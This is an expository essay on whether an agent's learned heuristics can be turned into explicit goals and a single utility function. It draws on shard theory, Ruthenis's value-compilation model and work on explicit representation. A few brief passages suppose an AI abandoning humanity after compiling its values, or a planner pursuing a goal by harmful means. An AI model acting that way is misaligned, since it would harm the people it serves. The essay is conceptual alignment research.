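# Whether an agent's learned values can be made explicit and turned into a utility function

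## The question and the terms it uses

People, animals and trained AI systems often pursue goals without having any description of them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want to know whether such an agent could work out the goals behind its own habits, combine them into a single scale of better and worse outcomes, and use it to plan. Many of their examples involve humans, and they use tools from decision theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science.

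A schoolteacher might have a habit of asking an easy question to any pupil near the back who has been quiet for a while. She never decided to do this. She happened to try it early in her career, the pupil brightened and joined in, and after hundreds of such moments she does it without thinking. The habit works in her classroom, but then her school moves its lessons online. A video call has no back row, and with thirty pupils muted, silence doesn't show her who is lost. Nothing triggers her habit, so the quiet pupils drift out of the lesson without her noticing.

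Suppose the teacher could say that she asks the back row easy questions to get every pupil to take part. She could then look for other ways to achieve this, even ones that don't resemble the habit, such as splitting the class into groups of four or asking for written answers. She could weigh participation against finishing the syllabus. She could also notice that the habit backfires for a pupil who dreads being called on.

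She might also misstate the habit's purpose. It may have been to end awkward silences, or to win the pupils' affection. In the old classroom one easy question achieved all of these at once, so she can't tell from her years of teaching which purpose the habit served. Online, they call for different lessons. If the purpose was only to end silences, she could talk for the whole hour.

### Terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as the teacher or a chess program. Its policy is the rule, however implemented, that maps its situation to its action. The teacher's policy covers what she would do in any situation that could arise in a lesson, including much that she could not describe. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score for its actions, a policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability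 that the agent takes action a in state s.

A heuristic is an agent's learned tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations without representing a reason for doing so. For example, one of the many heuristics in a teacher's policy might be to ask a silent pupil an easy question. A heuristic's contextual goal is the state of the world that it tends to bring about in the situations where it is active. On a generous reading, the contextual goal of the teacher's heuristic is for the pupil to join in. The teacher need not know this goal, or even have the concepts for it.

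A world model is a representation that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. The teacher can foresee, without asking a hard question, that one would embarrass the silent pupil. Formally, a world model is the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A planner is a process that uses a world model to search for actions that achieve a goal. The teacher is planning in this sense when she works out on Sunday how to run Monday's video lesson. She tests her ideas against her model of the class, so the model's accuracy limits how good her plan can be.

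A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Suppose the teacher gives 7 to a lesson in which everyone takes part but the last topic goes untaught, 4 to a lesson that covers every topic while six pupils sit silent, and 0 to a lesson that falls apart. Lecturing gets her the 4 for certain. Group work gives her a 60 per cent chance of the 7 and a 40 per cent chance of the 0, so its expected number is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2, and she chooses group work. If the chance of the 7 drops to 50 per cent, the expected number is 3.5 and she lectures.

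Much of the difficulty in turning heuristics into a utility function comes from how the two differ. A heuristic produces an action only when its cue appears. A utility function ranks every outcome, including outcomes the agent has never encountered, and the planner has to find a way to reach them. Anyone who makes the conversion therefore has to supply a ranking for situations in which the heuristics have never operated.

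### Reward and value

Reward is the signal that shapes an agent during training. For a program it is usually a number, while for a teacher it might be the small lift she feels when a pupil brightens. The training process uses reward to change the agent's policy, making whatever led up to the reward more likely in similar situations. An agent's values are what its choices come to aim at. The claim that a trained agent wants reward needs an argument, though it is easy to assume because textbooks commonly describe the learner's task as maximising reward.

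Whenever the teacher felt the lift, the pupil had also spoken, the silence had ended and the class had relaxed. Training that strengthened whatever led to the lift strengthened whatever led to these other events just as much, so the reward does not determine which of the four she comes to value. A choice that separates them, such as a pill that produces the lift while her pupils sit in silence, could show what she values. If she turns down the pill, she values something other than her reward.

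Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, made the same point about language models in 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. Training reduced GPT-4's predictive loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. Pope said that insofar as GPT-4 has goals at all, minimising that loss is not one of them unless someone prompts it in a very odd way.

There is disagreement about how often an agent's values differ from the reward used to train it. A question posted on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, presents both sides. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, holds that reward becomes an agent's target only under assumptions too narrow to cover the more powerful systems of the future. The essayist Gwern replies that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The answer depends largely on the algorithm. Some programs search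 through possible futures and score each one by its predicted reward, so reward is their target by design. In others, training only strengthens or weakens tendencies, and no step gives the agent a representation of reward to aim at. Language models are harder to classify because they absorb text about reward before any reward-based training starts, and that training can then strengthen the thoughts about reward they already have. An agent may well come to value its reward, but showing that it has requires evidence about that agent beyond the fact that it was trained with reward.

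A reward function can also fail to match what its designers value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix a person's terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, with instrumental goals, which are means to those ends. For example, a head teacher who wants pupils to learn and believes talkative classes learn more might pay teachers a bonus for getting pupils to talk. A teacher who treated the bonus as her goal would keep her pupils talking even after it stopped helping them learn.

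### Where the question came from

Pope and Turner's *The shard theory of human values* (September 2022) describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that are built by reward and activated by particular contexts. A summary of the same name from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, which triggers credit assignment. This process identifies the thoughts that led to the reward and strengthens them, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person towards the friend's company whenever the friend is nearby. On this account, the teacher's habit is already one of her values, alongside many others that are active in other contexts. LessWrong's overview page *Shard Theory* adds that shards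 can become sophisticated enough to be modelled as players in a negotiation, which might explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and the way people's values shift when they reflect.

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, accepted shard theory as basically correct and asked what happens once such an agent also has a capable planner. In *Value Formation* (2022), he answers that the planner would reverse-engineer the agent's heuristics and compile them into one utility function or a short list of general goals. He calls this combining of goals value compilation. He argues that training would not simply aim the planner at reward. Much of what the agent knows about doing well is in its heuristics and not in its world model, so a planner that bypassed them would work from a poorer picture of the world. The planner would therefore use the heuristics as evidence of what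 the agent is for. It would tend to identify causes of reward rather than reward itself, because a heuristic that exists because of reward may refer only to something that causes it, as a habit of good chess refers only to chess. The teacher who studied herself in this way would arrive at "pupils join in" and not at the lift. Ruthenis expects pressure towards value compilation because an agent with many separate goals works against itself, decides slowly and copes badly with unfamiliar surroundings.

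Shard theory may be too narrow a starting point for this. ErisApprentice's *Shard Theory* (2024) compares the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a cue or an action with what follows it, but the theory does not address top-down influences that may make the learning of values less local. For example, perhaps the teacher learned that every pupil counts from a lecture at training college, and her habit grew out of that idea. In that case she could put the value into words from the start, and there is less to reconstruct.

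Pope's own description of values adds a difficulty. On AXRP he divided values into which plans occur to people and how people then rank those plans against each other. People who think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of a fire crew bringing her out, not of an explosion that throws her corpse clear, although that too would get her out. A utility function built from the rankings people make would not score the explosion, because nobody considered it, but a planner that searches widely will consider it.

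Ruthenis and Pope also disagree about which habits count as values. Ruthenis concludes, with some hesitation, that a habit of folding blankets is a rudimentary value rather than merely a skill, but one too weak to affect decisions much. Pope distinguishes values from other habits largely by whether the person and other people endorse them. For example, someone who is better at Python than at JavaScript may gladly take a pill that reverses this, but she wants to remain a good person. On Ruthenis's view, the way the teacher holds her chalk goes into her utility function with a tiny weight, whereas on Pope's view she must decide which of her habits she endorses before the reconstruction can start, using the same values she was hoping to discover.

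The two also draw opposite lessons for AI. Pope thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. He compares this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph matches the original better pixel by pixel, but a painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to specify. Ruthenis's analysis led him to doubt any plan that works by guiding how values form. An AI might really like humanity at first, conclude during value compilation that it likes humanity only as an instance of something more abstract, and then give up humanity for a different instance.

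### Four separate questions

Ruthenis's picture contains several claims, and they can fail one at a time.

It is unclear whether anyone can recover the goals behind a set of heuristics. The teacher's conduct fits the goals of ending silences, drawing pupils in and winning affection equally well, so a visitor who watched every lesson she ever gave could not tell which goal she had. The teacher has some evidence that the visitor lacks, because she can imagine lessons that never took place and notice what she would be inclined to do in them, but it is uncertain how far to trust that evidence. Pope thinks that introspective reports tell us something about the mind that produces them, but that we should not necessarily believe their literal content.

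Even if an agent's goals are made explicit, they may not fit into one utility function. A teacher who knew each of her contextual goals exactly might still put participation ahead of coverage on Mondays and behind it on Fridays, or have no view on how many silent pupils are as bad as one untaught topic. For some patterns of preference, no utility function exists. There may also be too many utility functions. Ruthenis grants that several different final functions may be consistent with the same initial heuristics. He thinks this probably does little harm when people reflect on their values, but he worries about it for an AI, because perhaps humanity would survive under only some of those functions.

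One question is whether a planner can safely pursue the function. The teacher's habit operates only when its cue appears, and it can at worst embarrass someone. A planner with the goal that every pupil in the class speaks in every lesson has more options, such as moving the quiet pupils to another class. An error in the goal that made no difference while the teacher acted from habit can matter a great deal once a planner searches for the option with the highest utility.

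An agent might not adopt the function even if its values could be written as one. The teacher could write hers down, agree with every line and go on teaching by habit. Ruthenis expects heuristics to lose control of an agent as its planner becomes more capable. A commenter on his essay sees no reason why they should, and suggests that heuristics that have become general enough would direct the planner.

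## What it means to hold a value explicitly

Even if the teacher writes down her values, she may not use the list when she plans. The phrase "the agent's utility function" tends to hide this possibility. It may mean only that an observer can describe the agent as if it maximised some function. It may also mean that the agent contains a representation of what it values, or that the agent's planner can read such a representation and use it to choose actions. The third claim implies the second, but otherwise none of these claims implies another.

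### One robot, built three ways

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a corridor with rooms 1 to 5 and a charger in room 3. Its program is a table with one entry per room. The robot moves right in rooms 1 and 2, moves left in rooms 4 and 5, and stays put in room 3. An observer can predict every move by assigning the robot a utility of 1 for each minute in room 3 and 0 for each minute elsewhere. But nothing in the table refers to the charger or scores one room above another, and the robot has no planner. If someone moves the charger to room 5, the robot still goes to room 3 and stays there until its battery dies.

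An engineer now adds a memory cell containing the number 3 so that her colleagues can look up where the robot charges. The robot then contains a representation of its goal, at least in a thin sense, but the table still determines every move. Overwriting the 3 with a 5 changes only what the colleagues read.

Later she replaces the table with a planner. The planner reads the room number in the cell, uses a map of the corridor to work out where each move leads, and picks the move that brings the robot closest to that room. Overwriting the 3 with a 5 now sends the robot to room 5.

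Until somebody moves the charger or edits the cell, all three versions make the same moves, so the same utility function describes them equally well. Representation theorems give the conditions under which an agent's preferences fit some utility function. They show only that such an agent acts as if it were maximizing that function.

An agent can also hold one goal explicitly while another tendency stays implicit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program that people describe as thinking it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents that aim. The same program might well have an explicit goal of winning.

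### Accounts of explicitness

The number in the memory cell looks explicit because a person can immediately see what it stands for. The table contains the same information, but a person has to follow the moves from room to room to find that they all end in room 3. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, measures explicitness by this effort. The less computation an agent needs to extract a piece of information, the more explicitly the agent represents it. The numeral 5 represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. An agent that has memorised the powers of 5 can look the answer up, so explicitness depends on the agent as well as on the notation.

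On Kirsh's account, explicitness comes in degrees and need not involve language. Someone who hears a noise and points to its source knows explicitly where it came from, even if she couldn't describe the place in words. But a grammatical sentence can take a lot of work to understand. A strict cut-off that counted information as explicit only when the time needed to extract it stayed constant would exclude almost every sentence of English, because longer sentences take longer to understand.

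In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith uses the term "representational redescription" for the process by which knowledge in a mind becomes available to that mind. *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) recounts one of her examples. A child learning French correctly says "un mouchoir" for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Later the child may start saying "un de mouchoir" when the number matters, which is wrong but distinguishes the two meanings. The child then drops the extra word and sounds the same as before, but can now plan how to refer to things across a whole story.

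Karmiloff-Smith thought that success drives this process, not failure, and that children redescribe a skill after mastering it to understand it better. If values work the same way, an agent will often examine a habit that already works, so it will have no mistakes to help it find the right description. It may also perform worse for a while, like the child with the handkerchief, but the old skill need not disappear. According to *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, she held that children also redescribe their redescriptions, which gives them several levels of representation, and that they can pick the one that suits the task.

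Karmiloff-Smith and Andy Clark argued in 1993 that artificial neural networks never begin this process. A network stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections and does nothing further with it. McClelland agreed that this was true of standard networks, but described later work by his former student Andrew Lampinen that went further. Lampinen represented a game-playing strategy as a pattern of activity that sets the connections of another network, which made the strategy something a network could operate on. He then trained a network to turn patterns for winning into patterns for losing, and it could do this for games outside its training set. But Lampinen had set up the redescription himself, and McClelland wrote that no existing architecture did it unprompted, the way he believed human learners do.

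Alignment researchers met the same problem when they tried to define which trained systems have goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but the optimiser is the person who searched for a design that worked. By this definition, the corridor robot becomes an optimiser only when it gets its planner. However, the definition relies on an intuitive sense of "explicitly represented", and it requires only that the objective be available to the search.

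Ruthenis uses a slightly stricter definition, in which knowledge is explicit when it is in the world model, in a consistent format that the planner can use for any purpose. He admits that this is nearly circular, because he also defines the world model as whatever is accessible and consistently formatted.

These accounts disagree about a chess engine that scores positions with a fixed formula and searches for moves that lead to high scores. The engine is an optimiser with an explicit objective according to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The formula is still implicit on Karmiloff-Smith's account, because no other part of the engine can examine it or adapt it to another game. Ruthenis's criterion is met only within chess. Kirsh's measure gives different results for different questions, because scoring one position takes little computation, but working out that the formula favours bishops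 over knights might take thousands of positions.

Researchers disagree partly over whether a representation is explicit because of its form or because of what an agent does with it. Kirsh called these the structural and process views. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that keeps a requirement on structure but lets explicitness vary by degree. Carassa and Tirassa argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model is really about how a mind uses its knowledge rather than how it represents it.

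For someone who wants to give an agent's values to a planner, whether the planner can use a value matters more than the form it takes. The number in the memory cell was easy to read but had no effect. For this purpose, then, a value is explicit when the agent represents it in a form that its planner can read and use in any context. This makes explicitness relative to the planner. In practice it will also come in degrees, as Kirsh thought, because few values will be usable in every context.

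### Testing for an explicit value

If an agent's planner has access to a value, that should affect what the agent can do. Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in a forest at night who hears a crunching sound nearby and is suddenly on guard, without knowing why. If she works out that the reaction protects her from ambush, she can do things that the reaction alone would not let her do.

She can use the value before anything triggers the habit. For instance, she can avoid camping next to a waterfall, because the noise would drown out footsteps. But Ruthenis points out that people who imagine a scene vividly can trigger their habits as if they were there, and so predict what they would do without understanding why. The schoolteacher who plans a lesson by picturing a quiet pupil's face may only be running her habit in her head. Planning a written course would be a harder task, because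 nobody speaks in it and she would have no quiet pupil to picture.

The schoolteacher can also teach the value to someone else, but not all teaching shows that she holds it explicitly. A cook can show an apprentice how to flip an egg without being able to say which sensations in his hand he relies on, and the apprentice picks up the habit. If the schoolteacher explains what her easy questions are for, a trainee can devise a method she has never used. Her explanation is good evidence that she represents the purpose, though people's explanations of themselves can be wrong, and experiments on self-report try to measure how often. Failing to explain a purpose is weaker evidence that someone doesn't represent it, since a dancer may know exactly which movement she wants and be able to convey it only by moving.

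An explicit value should still guide the agent when its environment changes. Ruthenis imagines the camper in an alien world where she has to "listen" to magnetic fields, or in an office feud where the warning signs are memos. The robot with the planner passes an easy version of this test when the charger moves and someone updates the cell. A habit can pass by luck if its cue also appears in the new environment, as it would for the schoolteacher if her video software put a coloured border around anyone who hadn't spoken. The test is more informative when the old cue is missing and the old response is impossible.

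The difference between explicit and implicit values is perhaps clearest when two values conflict. Suppose the corridor robot has one table that leads it to the charger in room 3 and another that leads it to a parcel in room 5. In room 4, one table outputs left and the other outputs right. Training might build in a rule for which table takes priority, but neither table contains anything that could be used to weigh a flat battery against a late parcel. Ruthenis makes the same point about heuristics in general. Training can link them so that they activate together or block each other, but they can't use each other's purposes to work out a compromise. A planner that can read both goals can detect the conflict before the robot sets off, and send it to charge first if the parcel can wait.

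These tests can establish that the schoolteacher's planner uses a value, but they can't establish that this value was behind her habit.

### Values hidden in the categories

Even a perfect set of explicit values might leave out part of what a person values. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up the possibilities before comparing them. In reinforcement learning, this division is the state space, the set of states and actions an agent distinguishes. An agent can assign transition probabilities and Q-values (its estimates of the total future reward from taking an action in a state) only to states and actions it tells apart.

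Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, sincerely kept its laws, and later became an atheist. Masha's conscious thoughts, feelings and speech are now secular. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and her days still begin at sunset. The question affects what she eats, because "spicy or not?" might have led her to a different meal. Listing her explicit values wouldn't reveal this influence, since she now explicitly rejects the rule about meat and dairy.

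Aronowitz considers the reply that categories merely reflect values and add nothing to them. That would be right for an agent that someone had designed to get out of hedge mazes. The designer first fixes the reward, say for escaping quickly, and then looks for the most useful way to represent a maze:

value of representation *c* = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best policy the agent can form using the representation *c*, U(π_c) is the expected utility of following it, and C(c) is the cost of computing with *c*. An agent that navigates might need only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges must represent their height. An observer could guess each agent's job from its categories, but the categories follow from the reward and the circumstances, and someone who knew the reward would already know everything the agent values.

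People acquire their categories differently. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb and German does not. Other divisions, such as indoors versus outdoors, seem to be shared by nearly everyone. Old categories also persist in memory, and Aronowitz thinks this can be sensible, because rebuilding them whenever one's values change would take a lot of work and be risky. So a person's categories carry information that her present rewards don't, and her history and culture can explain this information. Aronowitz concludes that the best explanation is that the categories are part of the valuing itself.

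This changes the advice one would give someone like Hamza, who always picks whichever of the options he considers helps birds most. When he buys windows, he chooses double glazing over single because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters far more, but he doesn't think to compare windows on that basis. On the usual view, Hamza values birds and plans badly. If he regularly overlooks the distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, and he could become consistent by changing his categories, his explicit values or some of each. She also describes Zaid, who has no interest in birds but picks up his brother's bird-conscious way of seeing things. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure that this conclusion is intuitive.

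If an agent is asked to score a fixed set of outcomes, its scores can't distinguish between situations that count as the same outcome. Suppose a schoolteacher scores her lessons by how many pupils speak. A pupil who listens intently and a pupil who is asleep both count as silent, so no choice of utilities can separate them.

Not every such category may express a value. Presumably French speakers don't care more than German speakers about people changing direction. Aronowitz requires the extra information in a state space to be substantial and to have an intelligible cause, but grammar is an intelligible cause too. We therefore need a way to tell a category that matters to a person from one that has merely persisted. One could give Masha a meal planner that doesn't label foods as meat or dairy and see whether she misses the distinction. Aronowitz could object that this test treats Masha's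 present feelings as decisive, which is the assumption Aronowitz disputes. The evidence for cases like Masha's is also indirect, since Aronowitz found no experiment on whether people's abandoned values survive in their categories.

Her argument makes the reconstruction a bigger job, but I don't think it makes it impossible.

 

An agent can examine its categories as well as its habits, and it then has to work out the set of outcomes rather than assume it. Masha can ask herself why she still thinks in terms of meat and dairy, and decide what to do about it.

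The danger is greatest when the planner's world model is much better than the agent's. Aronowitz limits her claim to agents like us, who must simplify to plan. A planner that could consider every possibility separately would not need Masha's categories, so whatever they contributed would be lost, as with the unconsidered explosion in Pope's burning building, unless someone had written it into the utility function.

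### Found or constructed

Categories also cause trouble for an observer who relies on choices alone. The observer can infer a preference from Hamza's purchase only by assuming something about which options Hamza thought he had. This problem is relevant to an old dispute in economics over whether a utility function describes anything inside the agent.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. Mentalism is the view that they are features of the mind, as real as electrons, which scientists also can't observe directly. In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism, which holds that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. If they are right, and all versions of the corridor robot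 make the same choices, there is no further question about which version really has a utility function.

Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. They add that economists' evidence could grow beyond people's choices to include what people say and measurements of their bodies and brains.

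*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* disputes that there is a sharp line between the two camps. Many mentalists are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects. The article argues that their hypotheses therefore amount to claims about which outputs follow from which inputs. The robots partly support this, since overwriting the memory cell is an input, and it sends the robot with the planner to room 5 while the robot with the table stays in room 3. But economists can't normally edit their subjects' memories, so much depends on which inputs an observer may use. Moving an agent to a new environment or asking it to teach can reveal differences that a record of its ordinary choices would miss.

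A mentalist tries to find an agent's utility function and can fail or get it wrong, whereas a behaviourist constructs one and accepts any function that fits the agent's choices. The robot with the planner has a utility function to find, but the schoolteacher probably doesn't before she examines herself. She has habits, some explicit aims and a way of dividing up her class, and a single function that combined them would be a construction even on the mentalist view.

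Even a single habit may have no goal behind it. The vision scientist David Marr suggested that the visual system can recover an object's shape from its movement only by assuming that the object is rigid. Perhaps no part of the brain represents this assumption, and the process simply works when objects are rigid. Likewise, "pupils benefit from joining in" might be a fact about the old classroom that made the teacher's habit successful, without ever having been her aim.

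A constructed function can still be more or less faithful to what produced the agent's choices, and here the two readings have different implications. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Samir Okasha favours mentalism when decision theory is used to explain choices and behaviourism when it is used to prescribe them. Reconstruction involves both, because the teacher explains her habits in order to decide what to do next. If she only wanted her future choices to be consistent, the behaviourist reading might be enough. But a planner will take her into situations where she has to choose between "pupils join in" and "silences end" for the first time. A behaviourist has no reason to prefer either until her choices distinguish them, whereas a mentalist can look for evidence of what produced the habit, such as whether she used to feel relieved when a pupil gave a one-word answer and the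 room went quiet again.

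## A procedure for turning heuristics into goals and goals into a utility function

Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes the steps by which an agent might turn heuristics into goals and then into a utility function. He bases this conceptual model on assumptions about how training shapes an agent and on what people seem to do when they reflect on their values, not on experiments. He lists proofs that are still missing, including one that "heuristic" is a meaningful unit to divide a trained agent into. The model is still specific enough for a reader to check what each step assumes.

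### The parts of the agent

In the model, an agent's world model is a causal graph. Each node stands for a feature of the world, which may be as small as an atom or as large as a spider, and arrows show which features affect which. The agent observes some nodes and infers the rest. A heuristic reads a few nodes and recommends actions:

h: M → A

Here M is the part of the world model that the heuristic takes as input, and A is the set of actions it can recommend. For example, when the camper hears crunching at night, the heuristic's inputs are "night", "unfamiliar forest" and "crunching nearby", and it recommends looking round and getting ready to fight.

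Two heuristics can favor incompatible actions, so Ruthenis expects training to produce a shared channel that carries each heuristic's activation strength, a measure of how strongly it pushes for its action at that moment. The channel also lets one heuristic learn to fire whenever another does, instead of learning to detect the same features. The strengths have no common scale. If one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first is always outweighed when they conflict. Ruthenis does not specify the rule that turns the strengths and the favored actions into what the agent does.

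The planner develops last, in an environment too complex for heuristics alone. It takes the world model and a list of nodes with desired values, and searches for actions that bring the nodes as close as possible to those values. It can use the world model and the shared channel because both have a consistent format. The inner workings of the heuristics don't, because training didn't favour heuristics that were easy to read. The camper's planner can detect that she is alarmed and how strongly, but not which features of the sound alarmed her or what purpose her alarm serves.

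Training could help the planner understand the agent's heuristics by rewriting each one in a readable form, which would take many small changes per heuristic. It could also make the planner better at working out what the heuristics do. Ruthenis thinks improving the planner is plausibly faster, so he expects capable agents to develop a tendency to study themselves.

A commenter on the essay doubts that heuristics would be so opaque. The commenter argues that an agent that learns to predict its own internal states will learn to predict its heuristics too. Otherwise it would keep being surprised when it stopped to stare at the donuts after planning to walk straight out of the shop. The commenter also expects heuristics to share parts, because an agent doesn't need five separate ways to compute whether it can cross a room. Ruthenis replies that an agent that predicts its heuristics is modelling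 them from the outside, by watching what they do. Shared parts might give heuristics similar inputs and outputs, but the planner would still have no component it could inspect to find out what a heuristic is for. Both therefore expect the agent to learn about its heuristics largely by observing them, but they disagree about how much of this happens through ordinary learning and how much the planner has to do deliberately.

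### From a reaction to a goal

Suppose an animal attacks the camper soon after the crunching sounds, and she is ready for it. Afterwards she can look back and state a rule that she should get ready for a fight when she hears sounds like that at night. Ruthenis calls this a contextual behaviour, a pattern of action tied to a kind of situation. Once the rule is in her world model, she can follow it on purpose, even if she doesn't know why it works.

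She could learn more by waiting for other nights like that one, but they are rare and dangerous. Her planner can instead run the heuristic on imagined situations. It sets the world model to a hypothetical state, checks whether the heuristic fires, and works out what would follow if she obeyed it. Ruthenis expects an agent to have the machinery for this already, because planning requires it to imagine futures anyway. With made-up numbers, the camper's results might look like this:

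| Imagined scene | Strength of alarm | Risk of being surprised if she relaxes | Risk if she is on guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, strange forest, crunching close by | 8 | 40% | 10% |
| Night, strange forest, crunching far off | 4 | 20% | 8% |
| Daylight, open ground, crunching close by | 1 | 5% | 4% |
| Night, strange forest, heavy rain | 1 | 35% | 15% |

To get from the behaviour to a goal, the planner looks for a node that the heuristic consistently controls. It isn't enough for the node to change whenever the heuristic fires. The camper's heart races every time she is alarmed, but a racing heart is presumably not what her alarm is for. Ruthenis formally defines a contextual goal as a node paired with a target value, where the heuristic activates more strongly as the node moves away from its target. Her alarm doesn't get stronger when her pulse is slow, so her pulse doesn't meet the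 definition. The risk of being surprised meets it in the first three scenes, because the alarm is stronger when the risk is higher and being on guard lowers the risk.

In the rain she is nearly as likely to be surprised as in the first scene, but she feels barely any alarm. She could conclude that the heuristic is faulty because it relies on sounds that the rain drowns out. She could also conclude that it only makes her investigate noises and was never about surprise. The table fits both conclusions, and the procedure has no rule for deciding whether a heuristic is faulty or serves a different goal.

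If she decides that the goal is to avoid being taken by surprise, she can give it to her planner and derive new habits from it, such as watching for unfamiliar smells or for grass that moves without a sound. She can also use the goal to decide when to ignore the heuristic she inferred it from. Ruthenis imagines her in a forest that she is almost certain contains no dangerous animals or people. She hears rustling behind her, feels the urge to turn round and suppresses it.

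Her alarm presumably exists because it helped her or her ancestors survive. Ruthenis doesn't expect the planner to identify survival as the alarm's goal, because a heuristic's effects get noisier further along the causal chain. Being on guard reliably lowers the camper's risk of surprise, but whether she lives to old age also depends on her diet, the weather and many other things. The planner will therefore infer from the statistics that the alarm's goal is the nearer node, avoiding surprise.

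The procedure assumes that a heuristic's goal has a reasonably short description. Ruthenis bases this on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that the world divides into concepts that many different minds would arrive at. If heuristics are organised around such concepts, a planner can summarise each one briefly, as "win at chess" summarises a habit of playing good chess. The commenter asks whether there would be a single heuristic for all of chess, and Ruthenis grants that there would be many. This makes the goal harder to recover, because a habit of moving knights towards the centre, on its own, reveals little about winning. The planner may have to combine hundreds of such habits before it can recognise what any of them is for.

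The commenter also objects to Ruthenis's description of what heuristics contain. In *Value Formation*, a heuristic is in effect a statement that a certain action in a certain situation goes with higher reward, and training put it there because the statement is true. The commenter prefers to say that heuristics reflect historical facts about reward, and adds that even these facts held only in the situations where the agent was rewarded, provided that the learning algorithm was good. Ruthenis asks whether "evidence of historical facts of that form" would be acceptable. This small change weakens the inference, because a true statement about what brings reward would be a good guide to what the agent should do, while evidence about the past may be misleading. For example, a gambler who once won while wearing red socks may keep wearing them, even though the habit has no purpose for the planner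 to find.

Turning a heuristic into a goal also changes what kind of thing it is, because a heuristic maps situations to actions while a goal ranks states of the world. In a separate discussion, a critic gave Ruthenis the example of a child who has acquired a habit of working hard, and asked what it would mean to maximise a habit. Ruthenis answered that the child's world model has a node for how hard he is working. The habit tends to raise the node's value, so the planner could conclude that this value should be as high as possible, or perhaps above a certain level. The critic saw no reason for the planner to conclude either, since the child has only observed that at school he feels a tug towards staying quiet and thinks about how he is working hard. Ruthenis conceded that he wasn't entirely sure of the mechanism. His two versions of the goal would also lead to very different behaviour, since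 a child who wants to work as hard as possible would give up sleep, while one who wants to stay above a certain level could still take breaks.

### What directs the planner

The camper used her planner to study her heuristics, but in Ruthenis's account the heuristics control the planner at first. A new planner needs a goal. Training would take many steps to build one from reward, and the planner would contribute nothing until then. The heuristics are already much better than random behaviour, so training connects the planner to them.

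Ruthenis describes three forms this control could take and thinks people show all three. A heuristic can set the planner's problem, as when someone in pain can think only about how to end it. It can bias the search, as when someone reflexively avoids considering any plan that involves something she fears. It can also override the result, as when she staggers back from a threat before finishing a thought. As the planner recovers more of the goals behind the heuristics, it starts to set problems for itself.

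The commenter expects heuristics to keep directing the planner, and suspects that planners come from heuristics. Ruthenis agrees that this is likely, and suggests in a footnote that a planner might develop from the mechanism for settling conflicts between heuristics. He thinks the process would go the same way wherever the planner came from.

In the discussion about the hard-working child, Ruthenis gave an example to show what the planner adds. Someone who is afraid of spiders accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. She doesn't picture the night in detail, so she never thinks of spiders, nothing triggers her fear, and she wakes up with a spider on her nose. If she had held "avoid spiders" as an explicit goal, she could have checked the plan against it and declined the bet.

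The critic replied that a check changes nothing by itself. If she had no aversion to spiders, she would notice that the plan involved some and carry on planning. In the critic's view, she drops the plan because the thought of spiders now triggers her old fear, as the sight of them did. The critic does not believe in a separate planner and thinks planning is just heuristics running repeatedly, with each output becoming part of the next input, much as a language model generates text one piece at a time. Ruthenis answered that he assumes fairly strongly that the planner is separate, and that the rest of his model seems to follow naturally from that assumption.

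Ruthenis and the critic could both be right that an explicit goal would have kept her out of the haunted house. A test between their views would need someone who has lost her fear of spiders but still has the goal written in her world model. On Ruthenis's view, her planner could still reject plans that involve spiders. The critic would expect her to go to the haunted house unless some other heuristic stopped her, such as a dislike of breaking her own rules.

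### Combining goals

Once the planner has recovered a list of contextual goals, Ruthenis expects it to shorten the list. If the agent went through the whole list before acting, he says, somebody might attack it and take its food in the meantime.

In the first method, conjunction, the planner takes two goals and looks for a node further along the causal chain that they jointly control. This repeats the step from behaviours to goals, except that the planner now infers a more general goal from existing ones. For example, a teacher might have one habit that gets her about four answers per lesson from the back rows and another that gets her about six from the front. Since the two habits together keep each lesson at about ten answers, she concludes that her goal was ten answers per lesson, and she gives this new goal roughly the combined strength of the two original goals.

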